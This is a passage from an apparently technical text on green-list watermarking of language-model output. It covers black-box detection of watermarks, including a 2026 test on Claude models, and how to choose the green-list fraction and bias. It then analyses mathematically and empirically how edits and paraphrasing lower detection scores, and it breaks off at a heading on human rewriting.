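Without the key, nobody can rebuild the green lists or compute a text's z-score. But someone who can prompt the model can still test whether the model itself is watermarked. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test, which relies on the fact that the tokens that a green-list watermark favors depend on the preceding tokens.

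The prompt asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3" with a random fruit from a list of four. The test pairs ten openings with nine digits and collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. The repeated digit fills the watermark's context and the opening lies outside it, so in a marked model the choice of fruit should shift with the digit in the same way for every opening.

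The test takes the fruit the model picks most often and estimates its logit for each combination. It then flags the combinations where this logit is unusually far from the median for that opening. If the flags cluster at particular digits, the model may be watermarked. To check whether the clustering could be due to chance, the test shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffled table is at least as clustered as the real one.

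In their main results, Gloaguen and colleagues got median p-values from below 0.001 to 0.02 for open models with KGW watermarks. The lowest median for a model without a watermark was 0.149. They also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, none of which had an announced watermark, and got p-values between 0.64 and 1.00. A full test cost less than $3 at the prices of the time.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied the test to Claude, which Anthropic says it marks with a version of SynthID-Text. That method has no green lists, but like green-list watermarking it favours different words after different contexts, so the test should respond to it. In September 2026, ten configurations of the test found no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, but the same test did detect SynthID-Text on a small open model with a similar number of answers.

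One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves the next token unmarked when a context appears for a second time. The test spells out the digits in its prompt, and the model copies them. If the generator treats the prompt as part of the text so far, the copied digits count as a repeat, and the watermark switches off at the word the test measures. Desyatirikov reproduced this on Qwen2.5-3B. Including the prompt in the history raised the p-value from 0.0005 to 1.0, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude works this way.

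Changing the prompt to avoid the copying created other problems. When the prompt described the digits in words, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3, the test also gave a p-value of 0.0007 for an unmarked model. Naming a digit had changed which fruit the model tended to choose, and the test could not distinguish this shift from a watermark.

The final version showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without the spaces. Only the last digit varied. The p-value was 0.0005 on Fable and 1.00 on Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others, which could itself create a pattern. Desyatirikov had decided before collecting the data that refusals like these would rule out a positive verdict, so the result counted as inconclusive.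 Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, showed a shift as large as Fable's under this prompt.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the two older models as watermarked. Desyatirikov averaged the share of the model's favourite word for each digit, and measured the shift as the highest average minus the lowest. For Sonnet 5, the shift rose from 0.12 to 0.47 on the same prompts, with no refusals, and its pattern across the digits closely matched Fable's. The planned test gave a p-value of 0.016, between the limits for a positive and a negative verdict. Haiku 4.5 still gave a p-value of 1.00, although it was now listed as watermarked.

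Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. The comparison of Sonnet 5 with its own earlier answers supports this more strongly than comparisons between different models, whose answers may differ even without a watermark. The missed detections also show that a negative result is weak evidence when the operator does not disclose the watermark's settings, sometimes even after many queries. With 1,000 answers per combination, the test detected the weakest version of SynthID-Text on the open model in only 13% of trials.

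A positive result would be evidence about the model, not about any particular text. To check a specific essay or article, an outsider needs the operator's detector. During the September tests, Anthropic offered its detector only as a private preview for eligible organisations, and Desyatirikov did not have access.

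## Choosing the green-list fraction and the bias

An operator must choose the green-list fraction γ and the bias δ before the model generates any marked text. Only the generator uses δ, but the detector also uses γ to calculate the mean and variance of the number of green tokens expected in unmarked text. γ also limits how far marked text can stand out, because the share of green tokens can rise only from γ to 1. A larger δ always strengthens the signal, but it lowers the quality of the text somewhat. The best γ is an intermediate value that depends on how freely the model can choose its words.

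### Signal per token

The simplest case is a flat distribution, in which thousands of tokens are equally likely. The green tokens then have a combined probability of γ before the bias. Putting γ into the earlier formula for the green probability, with α standing for e^δ, gives

μ = γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

The per-token signal d is μ − γ. For detection, its size matters relative to the chance variation of one token's mark, which has a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)). Dividing one by the other gives the signal in standard deviations:

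(μ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)) = (α − 1)√(γ(1 − γ)) / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

For δ = 2, the formula gives these values:

| γ | Green probability μ | Signal d | Signal in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.461 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 1.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.230 | 1.06 |

A smaller green list makes each green token less likely by chance and therefore stronger evidence of a watermark. But if the list is too small, even a strong bias leaves most tokens red. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the formula peaks at γ = 1/(1 + e^δ), where exactly half of the marked tokens are green. The best γ is about 0.27 for δ = 1, 0.12 for δ = 2, and below 0.01 for δ = 5.

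This optimum is derived from the formula and holds only for flat distributions, but the original experiments broadly agree with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted the average z-score of 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B against their perplexity for several combinations of γ and δ. They found that a γ of 0.1 was Pareto-optimal, meaning no other fraction they tried gave a stronger watermark for the same loss of quality.

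In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues nevertheless used a γ of 0.25 and a δ of 2 as their standard setting, because it lay close to the best trade-off in that plot. One argument for the larger fraction is that it makes the z-scores of marked texts vary less, and a high average z-score does not guarantee high power when the scores vary widely. With a γ of 0.1, a marked token is green only 45% of the time, so the green count varies widely from text to text. The standard deviation of the z-scores is 1.66 at this setting, compared with 1.05 for a γ of 0.25 and 0.65 for a γ of 0.5.

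For a 50-token text, a detector that uses exact p-values and allows at most 3.2 false positives per 100,000 texts needs 40 green tokens if γ is 0.5, 27 if γ is 0.25 and 16 if γ is 0.1. If the tokens come from flat distributions with a δ of 2, the detector's power is 96.9%, 99.7% and 97.9%, respectively. A γ of 0.25 gives the highest power of the three, although a γ of 0.1 gives a higher average score.

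### When the model has less choice

Real next-token distributions are rarely flat. Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, a single-author statistics paper, gives an exact expression for the general case. If the green tokens at some position have a combined probability P before the bias, the bias raises it by

(α − 1)P(1 − P) / (1 + (α − 1)P)

The per-token signal is the average of this quantity over all the green lists the key could produce. The quantity is zero when P is 0 or 1, because the bias has no effect when every plausible token has the same colour. In a flat distribution, P equals γ for every green list. When one token dominates, P is high if that token is green and low if it is red, which makes the signal smaller.

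The best γ also changes. The next table shows the signal, in standard deviations, that Ye's expression gives for three distributions, again with a δ of 2 and a large vocabulary.

| Next-token distribution | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over thousands of tokens | 0.76 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| One token at 0.8, the rest flat over thousands | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| One token at 0.8, one other at 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

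When the model is choosing between two words, the watermark can affect the choice only if one is green and the other red. The probability of this is 2γ(1 − γ), which is highest when γ is 0.5. A small green list usually leaves both words red, so a γ of 0.1, which is an advantage where the model has many good options, is a disadvantage here. A γ of 0.25 is not far from the best value in any of the three rows, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who does not know what users will ask for.

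Ye also proves that, for a given limit on the top token's probability, the signal is weakest when there are only two candidate tokens. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, a position where no token's probability exceeds 0.8 has a signal of at least 0.154, compared with 0.381 for a flat distribution. If the limit is 0.99, the minimum falls to 0.017.

### A lower limit on the green count

Ye's expression needs the full distribution at every position. The original KGW theorem requires only the average spike entropy S, the measure of spread introduced with the embedding procedure. It states that the expected number of green tokens in a marked text of T tokens is at least

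μ · T · S

where μ is the green probability for a flat distribution. The proof by Kirchenbauer and colleagues goes token by token:

1. Suppose token k, with probability pₖ, is green. After the bias its probability is αpₖ divided by a sum in which the other green tokens count α times and the red ones once.
2. This sum depends on which other tokens happen to be green. Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions, shows that the average result is lowest when all the other tokens are equally likely.
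3. In that lowest case, token k's probability is at least α / (1 + (α − 1)γ) times pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), where m is the modulus in the definition of spike entropy.
4. Token k is green with probability γ. Multiplying by γ and adding up over the vocabulary gives μ times the spike entropy at that position, and adding up over positions gives the theorem.

For a flat distribution over a large vocabulary, S is almost 1, so the limit is close to μ per token. When the next token is certain, S is at its minimum and the limit, μS, equals γ, the rate of green tokens in unmarked text.

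Between the extremes, the theorem's lower bound can be far below the actual share of green tokens. In the six-token example, "Obama" had a probability of 0.97, and the chosen token was green 55.8% of the time. The theorem guarantees only 51.8%, so its surplus over 50% is less than a third of the actual one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the bound quite tight at small values of δ and too low at larger ones. An operator who used it to choose δ would therefore tend to pick a stronger bias than necessary.

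### How the score grows with length

A longer text scores higher because the expected surplus of green tokens grows faster than the chance variation. If the average signal is the same for every token, the average z-score for T tokens is √T times that signal in standard deviations, so a text four times as long scores twice as high. The marked texts in the 2023 test averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200, a z-score of 8.4. At the same green share, 50 tokens would score 4.2 and 800 tokens 16.8.

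A text of T tokens scores highest when every token is green. Its z-score is then √(T(1 − γ)/γ), so it needs at least 16γ/(1 − γ) tokens to reach a z of 4. That is 48 tokens for a γ of 0.75, 16 for 0.5, 6 for 0.25 and 2 for 0.1. Texts of 6 or 2 tokens are too short for the normal approximation to be reliable. With a γ of 0.1, for example, two unmarked tokens are both green once in a hundred times. If the detector uses exact p-values and allows at most 3.2 false positives per 100,000, the shortest all-green text that passes has 15 tokens for a γ of 0.5, 8 for 0.25 and 5 for 0.1.

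Ordinary marked text contains red tokens and takes longer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a formula for the length at which a weak signal should reach a chosen z-score. If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε) instead of γ, then

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

For example, if γ is 0.25 and 30% of the tokens are green, then ε is 0.2 and the average score reaches the threshold of 4 at 1,200 tokens. With half the surplus, it takes 4,800 tokens. The same formula applies when edits have removed part of the surplus. It gives the length at which the average score equals the threshold. Only about half of such texts pass at that length, so reliable detection requires longer texts.

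By the same arithmetic, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the number of tokens needed for an average score of 4 depends heavily on the text. If the model's next-token distributions are flat, about 28 tokens are enough. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it takes about 170. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it takes almost 14,000, which is more than most documents contain.

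The way the software picks tokens also affects the z-score. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Because the bias raises the probability of green tokens, the search tends to find fluent sequences that contain many of them. With eight candidates, a γ of 0.25 and a δ of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z-score above 5 from as few as 35 tokens, with very little increase in perplexity.

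### Detection rates on unedited text

The main test of the scheme in 2023 used OPT-1.3B, with texts of about 200 tokens, a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 2. The average spike entropy was 0.807, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 142.2 green tokens. The texts averaged about 17 more than that. With a threshold of 4, the detector found 98.4% of the marked texts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also calculated the expected power, the share of watermarked texts the detector should catch. Using the theorem's lower limit on the green count and a normal distribution, they got 98.6% for a text of average entropy. This is close to the measured 98.4% partly by luck, because the calculation underestimates the green count, which lowers the predicted power, and ignores differences between texts, which raises it. With the observed average of 159.5 green tokens, the same calculation predicts a miss rate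 of about 5 in 10 million. The measured miss rate was 1.6%, some 30,000 times higher.

Nearly all of that gap comes from unusual texts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector identified all 375 that remained. Most of the texts it missed were memorised or formulaic passages, such as the sports interview and the ice hockey report described earlier.

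The other settings in the test show the separate effects of the two parameters. The table gives the share of marked texts that the detector found when the software drew tokens at random. Each row covers about 500 texts.

| δ | γ | Detected at z = 4 | Detected at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
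| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 affects detection far more than any other change in the table. At δ = 1, the typical text scores close to the threshold, so raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes the detector miss about a quarter more of all texts. At δ = 2, the same change makes it miss fewer than one in a hundred more. Detection with the smaller green list is slightly better at δ = 2 and slightly worse at δ = 1. For flat distributions, the formula favours γ = 0.25 at both values of δ, so the reversal might reflect the many positions with few candidates. The difference of 3.8 points could also be chance in samples of this size. Beam search helped most where the bias was weak. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, it raised the detection rate at z = 4 from 76.7% to 87.3%.

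Results from 2026 on newer small models look much the same. *SemField* (2026), a paper on a watermark based on meaning, tested KGW for comparison. At a false positive rate of 1%, the KGW detector found 99.6% of unedited texts from each of two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports the same figure at that rate, averaged over several small open models and three collections of text. However, a 1% rate is much more lenient than a z-score threshold of 4. The ice hockey report, which the detector missed in the 2023 test, would just clear the threshold for a 1% rate.

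The *ByteMark* tests also measured the harm from a tokenizer mismatch. When Wang and Li gave the KGW detector another model's tokenizer, it found only about 1.5% of the watermarked texts, barely more than its false positive rate.

*DMark* (2025) adapts the green-list method to diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in varying order instead of strictly from left to right, and tests several values of γ and δ. Detection weakened when the green list was too large. With a δ of 2, the detector found 96.6% of marked texts on news and web prompts when γ was 0.25, but only 60.6% when it was 0.75. This fits the formula, which gives a γ of 0.75 less than half the signal of 0.25. Detection was unreliable at every γ when δ was 1, and almost perfect when δ was 5 or more, but those higher values damaged the text. The paper recommends a γ of 0.5 with a δ of 2, which detected over 92%.

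### Why one setting does not suit every task

The tests with detection rates near 100% mostly asked a model to continue a passage freely. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, compared a green-list watermark with their own method on WaterBench, a collection of six tasks that range from long answers to computer code. The average z-scores of the green-list texts were much lower on some tasks than on others:

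| Task | δ = 1 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 2.58 | 5.87 |
| Questions about finance | 1.58 | 4.33 |
| News summaries | 1.40 | 3.37 |
| Code completion | 1.09 | 2.55 |
| Knowledge understanding | 1.38 | 1.51 |
| Knowledge memorisation | 0.64 | 1.46 |

With a δ of 1, no task had an average z-score above 4, and with a δ of 3 only two did. The scores reflect both the length and the content of the answers, since short answers give the detector few tokens and factual ones give the model few options. A stronger bias only partly compensates for this. For the knowledge-understanding task, tripling δ raised the average z-score by only 0.13, while Tsur and colleagues measured a drop in the quality score from 30 to 26.6. For that task, collecting a longer sample of text helps detection more than raising δ.

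The watermark may also have less effect on text from newer models, because they more often give one token most of the probability. Ye generated text with the same prompts and settings from two base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants. In the KGW texts from OPT-1.3B, the top token had a probability above 0.9 at 9.8% of the scored positions, compared with 17.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, released three years later. The share of positions above 0.99 rose from 4.1% to 8.5%. Ye notes that assistants produce text with even lower entropy, which makes detection harder.

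Model size seems to have a similar effect. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a 2025 paper, tested several watermarks that a model adds while rewording an existing text. Larger models preserved quality better at a given watermark strength, but only the small ones could reach high strengths. The detection rates of 99% and more come from models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, so rates are probably lower for the much larger assistants most people use.

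## Predicting and measuring what edits do to the score

The detection rates near 99% in the early tests were for unedited texts. Edits lower the score, and the average drop can be predicted from the score before editing, the share of tokens that change, and the context width h.

### One replaced word

Suppose a watermarked text contains the sentence "The committee approved a modest budget for the library", and each word is a single token. An editor who doesn't have the key changes "modest" to "small".

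The model may have chosen "modest" partly because it was green. The editor chose "small" without regard to colour, so it is green only with probability γ, like any token in unmarked text.

The edit can also change the colours of words that the editor left alone. With h = 1, the green list for "budget" used to depend on "modest" and now depends on "small". The new list is unrelated to the one the generator used, so "budget" is now green only with probability γ. The list for the next word doesn't change, because it depends only on "budget". With h = 4, the edit changes the lists for "budget", "for", "the" and "library". With h = 0, every position uses the same fixed list, so the edit affects only the replaced word.

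Replacing a token affects that token and the h tokens after it. Each was green with probability γ + d before the edit, where d is the per-token signal, and is green with probability γ afterwards, so one replacement removes (h + 1)d green tokens on average. In the main KGW test, 159.5 of 200 tokens were green and γ was 0.5, so d was about 0.3. A replacement would therefore remove an average of 0.3 green tokens with h = 0, 0.6 with h = 1 and 1.5 with h = 4. Each green token adds 0.14 to the z-score at this length, so even with h = 4 a single replacement lowers the score by only about 0.2.

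Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the effect on later tokens "attack amplification". In their example, h is 5, γ is 0.5 and every token starts green. Changing one token turns an average of 2.5 of the next five tokens red, in addition to any effect on the changed token.

### Replacing a share of the text

When an editor makes many changes, the affected stretches overlap, so the losses don't simply add up. It is easier to work out how many tokens keep their signal. Suppose the editor replaces a share r of the tokens at random positions:

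1. A given token survives with probability 1 − r.
2. All h tokens in its context survive with probability (1 − r)^h.
3. The token keeps its original colour for certain only if both things happen, which has probability (1 − r)^(h+1).
4. Tokens that meet this condition are green with probability γ + d, and all the others with probability γ. The expected green count is therefore γT + dT(1 − r)^(h+1).
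5. The detector subtracts γT and divides by the same standard deviation as before, because T has not changed.

On average, then,

z after editing = z before editing × (1 − r)^(h+1)

*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (Milis, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for watermarked audio. It uses r for the share of tokens that survive, so its formula has r^(h+1) instead of (1 − r)^(h+1).

The next table applies the rule to the main KGW test, which had an average z-score of 8.4 before editing. That test used h = 1, and the other columns assume the same starting score.

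| Share replaced | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

When an editor replaces 30% of the tokens, the average score stays well above the usual threshold of 4 with a fixed list (h = 0) and just above it with one token of context (h = 1). With four tokens of context (h = 4), the average drops to a score that unmarked text often reaches by chance. The average falls to 4 at about 52% replacement for h = 0, 31% for h = 1, 22% for h = 2 and 14% for h = 4.

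With h = 4 and 30% of the tokens replaced, only 17% of tokens keep their signal, although 70% are still the model's own. The detector has no record of which tokens lost their context, so it still counts every token at full weight.

Edits weaken SelfHash less than an ordinary four-token context, because only the token with the smallest hash affects the seed. When an edit replaces one of the four tokens, there is a one-in-four chance that the old token had the smallest hash. The new token may also have a smaller hash than the other three, which raises the chance of a changed seed to two in five. If the editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the average score falls from 8.4 to about 3.5, which is between the results for ordinary contexts of one and two tokens.

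### Insertions and deletions

Inserting unmarked text lowers the score. If someone adds m unmarked tokens to the end of a text of T tokens, the expected green count and the amount that the detector subtracts both rise by γm. The expected surplus of green tokens stays the same, but the standard deviation grows with the length of the text, so the average score is multiplied by √(T/(T + m)). Doubling the length of the 200-token text with unmarked material lowers its average score from 8.4 to 5.9, and adding about 685 unmarked tokens instead lowers it to 4.

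Insertions scattered through the text also disturb the contexts. Suppose an editor inserts one token after a share q of the original tokens. An original token keeps its green list only if no insertion falls in the h gaps between the first token of its context and the token itself. The insertions therefore multiply the score by (1 − q)^h / √(1 + q).

Deletion makes the text shorter and brings together tokens that used to be apart. If an editor deletes a share q at random, T(1 − q) tokens remain, and each keeps its list with probability (1 − q)^h. The surplus falls by a factor of (1 − q)^(h+1). The standard deviation also falls, by a factor of √(1 − q), so the score shrinks by (1 − q)^(h+½). For edits to 15% of the 200-token text, the predicted average scores are:

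| Edit | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 15% | 7.2 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Insert 15% | 7.8 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Delete 15% | 7.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

Replacement lowers the z-score the most because it removes a marked token and leaves an unmarked one in the count. But the differences between types of edit are small compared with the effect of the context width.

One long insertion lowers the score much less than scattered ones. If the 30 extra tokens form one block in the middle of the text, only the h tokens after the block lose their context. With h = 4, the predicted score is 7.7 instead of 4.1. Dilution is the main problem when somebody pastes a marked passage into a much longer document, a case that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested separately.

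### Where the assumptions can fail

These rules assume that the editor chooses positions at random and chooses new words without regard to their colours. They also assume that each replacement swaps exactly one token for another and that every marked token carries the same signal. Real editing departs from each of these assumptions to some degree.

People tend to edit in clusters, for example by rewriting one sentence and leaving the next alone. Clustered edits preserve more of the watermark than scattered ones. If an editor rewrites 60 consecutive tokens out of 200, the other 140 survive, and with h = 4 only four of them lose their context. The predicted score is 5.7, compared with 1.4 when the same number of replacements are scattered at random.

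Editors also tend to replace the words that carry more of the watermark signal. Someone polishing a text is more likely to replace "modest" than "Obama" after "Barack", and the bias toward green tokens could more easily have affected the choice of "modest". If the whole green surplus came from half the tokens and all the edits fell on that half, replacing 30% of the text would remove 60% of the signal even with a fixed list, twice as much as the rule predicts.

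Because words and tokens don't match exactly, a count of edited words can understate the share of edited tokens. Replacing a three-token word removes three tokens, and changing a space or line break can alter how the tokenizer divides the next word.

Milis and colleagues compared the rule with measurements on MusicGen, a model that generates music as a sequence of tokens. To check a recording, the detector must convert the sound back into tokens. This step doesn't always recover the original tokens, and the errors act as edits. The researchers estimated the error rate and the strength of the watermark from one set of samples, then used these estimates to predict the scores of another set.

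With γ = 0.5, Milis and colleagues predicted z-scores of 5.9, 4.8 and 3.9 for context widths of 0, 1 and 2, and they measured 5.4, 5.7 and 4.6. These predictions imply that about 81% of the tokens were unchanged. Across eight values of γ, the correlation between prediction and measurement was between 0.85 and 0.95.

For the wider contexts, h = 1 and h = 2, the rule predicted too low a score at every value of γ. The largest gap for h = 2 was at γ = 0.1, where the prediction was 4.1 and the measured score was 7.6. Clustered errors could explain some of this but not all, since several scores for h = 1 were higher than the rule would predict even if the context were undamaged. In those settings, the watermark was probably stronger before the edits than the researchers estimated.

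### An editor who knows the colours

An editor with the key could lower the z-score more by deliberately choosing red tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues work out the worst case for their hard rule. They start with a text of 1,000 green tokens, which has a z-score of 31.6 with γ = 0.5 and h = 1.

The editor changes 200 tokens. Each new token can be red and can also turn the next token red, so the changes produce at most 400 red tokens and leave at least 600 green ones. The z-score is still (600 − 500)/√250, or about 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more.

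An editor without the key would lower the z-score far less with the same number of changes. If the changes are at random positions, the rule predicts 820 green tokens and a z-score of 20. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate 800 green tokens because they don't account for overlaps between the affected pairs.

The conclusion that an editor must change about a quarter of the tokens to remove the watermark assumes that the text starts all green. The soft rule leaves a much smaller margin. In the 200-token test, the average text had about 31 more green tokens than it needed to pass the threshold. If each change removes two green tokens, a fully informed editor would use up that margin by changing 16 tokens, or 8% of the text. An operator who relies on KGW against informed editors therefore has to keep the key secret.

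### How much more text the detector needs

A weakened watermark can still be detectable in a longer text. The length formula from Kirchenbauer and colleagues follows directly from the z-score. If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), the expected surplus is εγT tokens, and

z = εγT / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = ε√(γT/(1 − γ))

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

Random replacement multiplies ε by (1 − r)^(h+1), so it multiplies the required length by 1/(1 − r)^(2h+2).

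For the texts in the main KGW test, ε was 0.595, so without edits the average score would reach 4 at about 45 tokens. If an editor replaces 30% of the tokens, the required length rises to about 92 tokens with h = 0, 188 with h = 1 and 1,600 with h = 4. If the editor replaces half of them, it rises to about 720 tokens with h = 1 and 46,000 with h = 4.

At these lengths, the detector finds only about half of the edited texts. Finding 95% of them requires an average score of about 5.6, which takes roughly twice as many tokens.

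The formula also explains why Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to ask how much text a detector needs, rather than whether a watermark survives a certain edit. Any remaining surplus of green tokens is detectable in principle if the text is long enough. But a school essay or an email has a fixed length, which may be too short for detection.

### Replacing words with another model

The first KGW paper also tested word replacement, using the same model and settings as its main test. The experiment simulates an editor who doesn't know which tokens are green. A program hides a randomly chosen word, and T5-Large, a smaller language model, suggests words that would fit the gap. The program inserts a suggestion that differs from the original. It repeats this until the number of replacements reaches a set share of the text's length or T5 has no more suitable suggestions.

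The table compares the detection rates Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured on 487 texts with the average score the replacement rule predicts for the same share.

| Budget | Predicted average z | Detected at z = 4 | Detected at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 (measured) | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 6.8 | 81.9% | 57.7% |
| 30% | 4.1 | 35.3% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 3.9% | 1.2% |

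The rule predicts the overall decline about right but underestimates the damage from light editing. At a budget of 10%, it predicts an average z-score of 6.8, but 42% of the texts scored below 5, so the median was only slightly above 5. This is probably because a single replacement often changed more than one token. T5 could fill a gap with several tokens, and its tokenizer may also have altered some spacing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues don't measure these effects separately.

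At 70%, by contrast, the prediction is too low. If every text had an average score of 0.8, fewer than 0.1% would exceed 4, but 3.9% did. Texts differ in how much signal they start with, and in some the program may have run out of suggestions before it reached its budget.

Heavy replacement also made the text worse. At a budget of 30%, average perplexity was about three times that of the original watermarked text, which means many of the replacements fitted badly. A careful human editor who changed as many words would probably damage the text less.

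The detector found more of the edited texts when they had been generated with beam search, because those texts contained more green tokens to begin with. At the 30% budget and a threshold of 4, it found 65.2% of them, compared with 35.3% of the texts generated by random sampling.

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) edited randomly chosen tokens, which is closer to the rule's assumptions. Their texts came from versions of Llama 2 7B that they had trained to imitate a watermark, so the models produced it without any change to the sampling software. The p-values stayed low until about 20–30% of the tokens had changed.

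Whether the watermark is still detected after edits depends on the threshold. For h = 1 and δ = 2, one of the trained models had a median p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ on unedited 200-token texts, or a z-score of about 5.7. The replacement rule predicts that the z-score falls to 3.6 (p ≈ 0.0001) after edits to 20% of the tokens and to 2.8 (p ≈ 0.003) after edits to 30%. Either result would count as strong evidence in most scientific papers, but both are below a z-score threshold of 4.

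### Why a high AUC can hide missed texts

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' T5 test, a budget of 10% lowered the AUC by only 0.01, but it lowered the share of texts detected by more than 16 percentage points at z = 4 and by 40 at z = 5.

A watermarked text with a z-score of 3 scores higher than almost every unwatermarked text, so it barely lowers the AUC, but a detector with a threshold of 4 would still miss it.

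Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked texts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average score of the marked texts then determines all the other figures:

| Average z of marked texts | AUC | Detected at a 1% false positive rate | Detected at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 99.99% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 2% |

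Once the AUC is close to 1, it is a poor measure of how much of the watermark remains. An editor could lower the average score from 6 to 4 and barely change the AUC, even though the detector would then miss half the texts at the stricter threshold.

In the most recent test of light editing, from October 2026, Wang and Li edited KGW texts of about 200 tokens, generated by three small open models with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. A program either deleted each word with a probability of 15% or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the text's length at random positions. The AUC stayed between 0.9985 and 0.9999 in all six combinations of model and edit.

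For texts from Pythia-1.4B, deletion lowered the AUC from 0.9998 to 0.9985, so a randomly chosen unmarked text outscored a marked one about 15 times in 10,000 instead of twice. The insertion and deletion formulas predict a loss of a little over a fifth of the score with h = 1, and about half with h = 4. An AUC this high is compatible with a loss of a fifth and, if the watermark was strong enough to begin with, even a loss of half. Wang and Li warn that a high AUC after editing doesn't imply a high detection rate at the threshold for unedited text. They don't report detection rates for the edited texts, so their result shows only that the two groups remained well separated overall.

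### Paraphrase by another model

A paraphrase changes words, word order and sentence boundaries at the same time, so there is no single share of replaced tokens to put into the formula. Some of the watermark can survive because paraphrases reuse names, technical terms and stock phrases. With h = 1, a token keeps its original colour if the paraphrase keeps both it and the token immediately before it. A long word made of several tokens can preserve part of the signal by itself.

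In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues paraphrased watermarked texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and with Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing. Neither paraphraser added a watermark of its own. The detector's AUC was above 0.999 on the original texts. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens.

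Paraphrasing weakened detection less when the texts were longer. When the originals had 600 tokens, the AUC fell by less than 0.1 and stayed above 0.9. The paraphrasers also shortened these texts. Dipper cut them to about 500 tokens, and GPT-3.5, which tended to summarise, cut them to about 300. Part of the loss therefore came from having fewer tokens to count, and the rest from changes in wording.

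Kirchenbauer and colleagues also varied the context width while holding the other settings fixed, and found that watermarks with small widths survived GPT-3.5's paraphrases best. With the basic hash, where changing any token in the context changes the list, detection got worse as the context grew. The exponent h + 1 predicts this pattern, even though paraphrasing is far from random replacement.

Wang and Li repeated the experiment in 2026 with three paraphrasers on texts of about 200 tokens from Pythia-1.4B. The AUC for KGW was 0.979 after Parrot, which rewrites one sentence at a time. It was 0.864 after Dipper and 0.899 after Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that they asked to preserve the facts and the approximate length. These last two values are within the range of the 2023 results. They are also higher than those for SynthID-Text, whose AUC fell to 0.704 after Dipper and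 0.792 after Mistral.

These AUCs are still too low for a detector that must rarely flag an honest writer's text. With the bell curves from the table above, they correspond to average z-scores of about 2.9 for Parrot, 1.5 for Dipper and 1.8 for Mistral. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would find roughly 71% of the Parrot texts, 22% of the Dipper texts and 30% of the Mistral texts. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the scores of paraphrased texts are probably more spread out than these bell curves. Even so, few of the Dipper and Mistral texts are likely to reach a z-score of 4.

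### Rewriting by people

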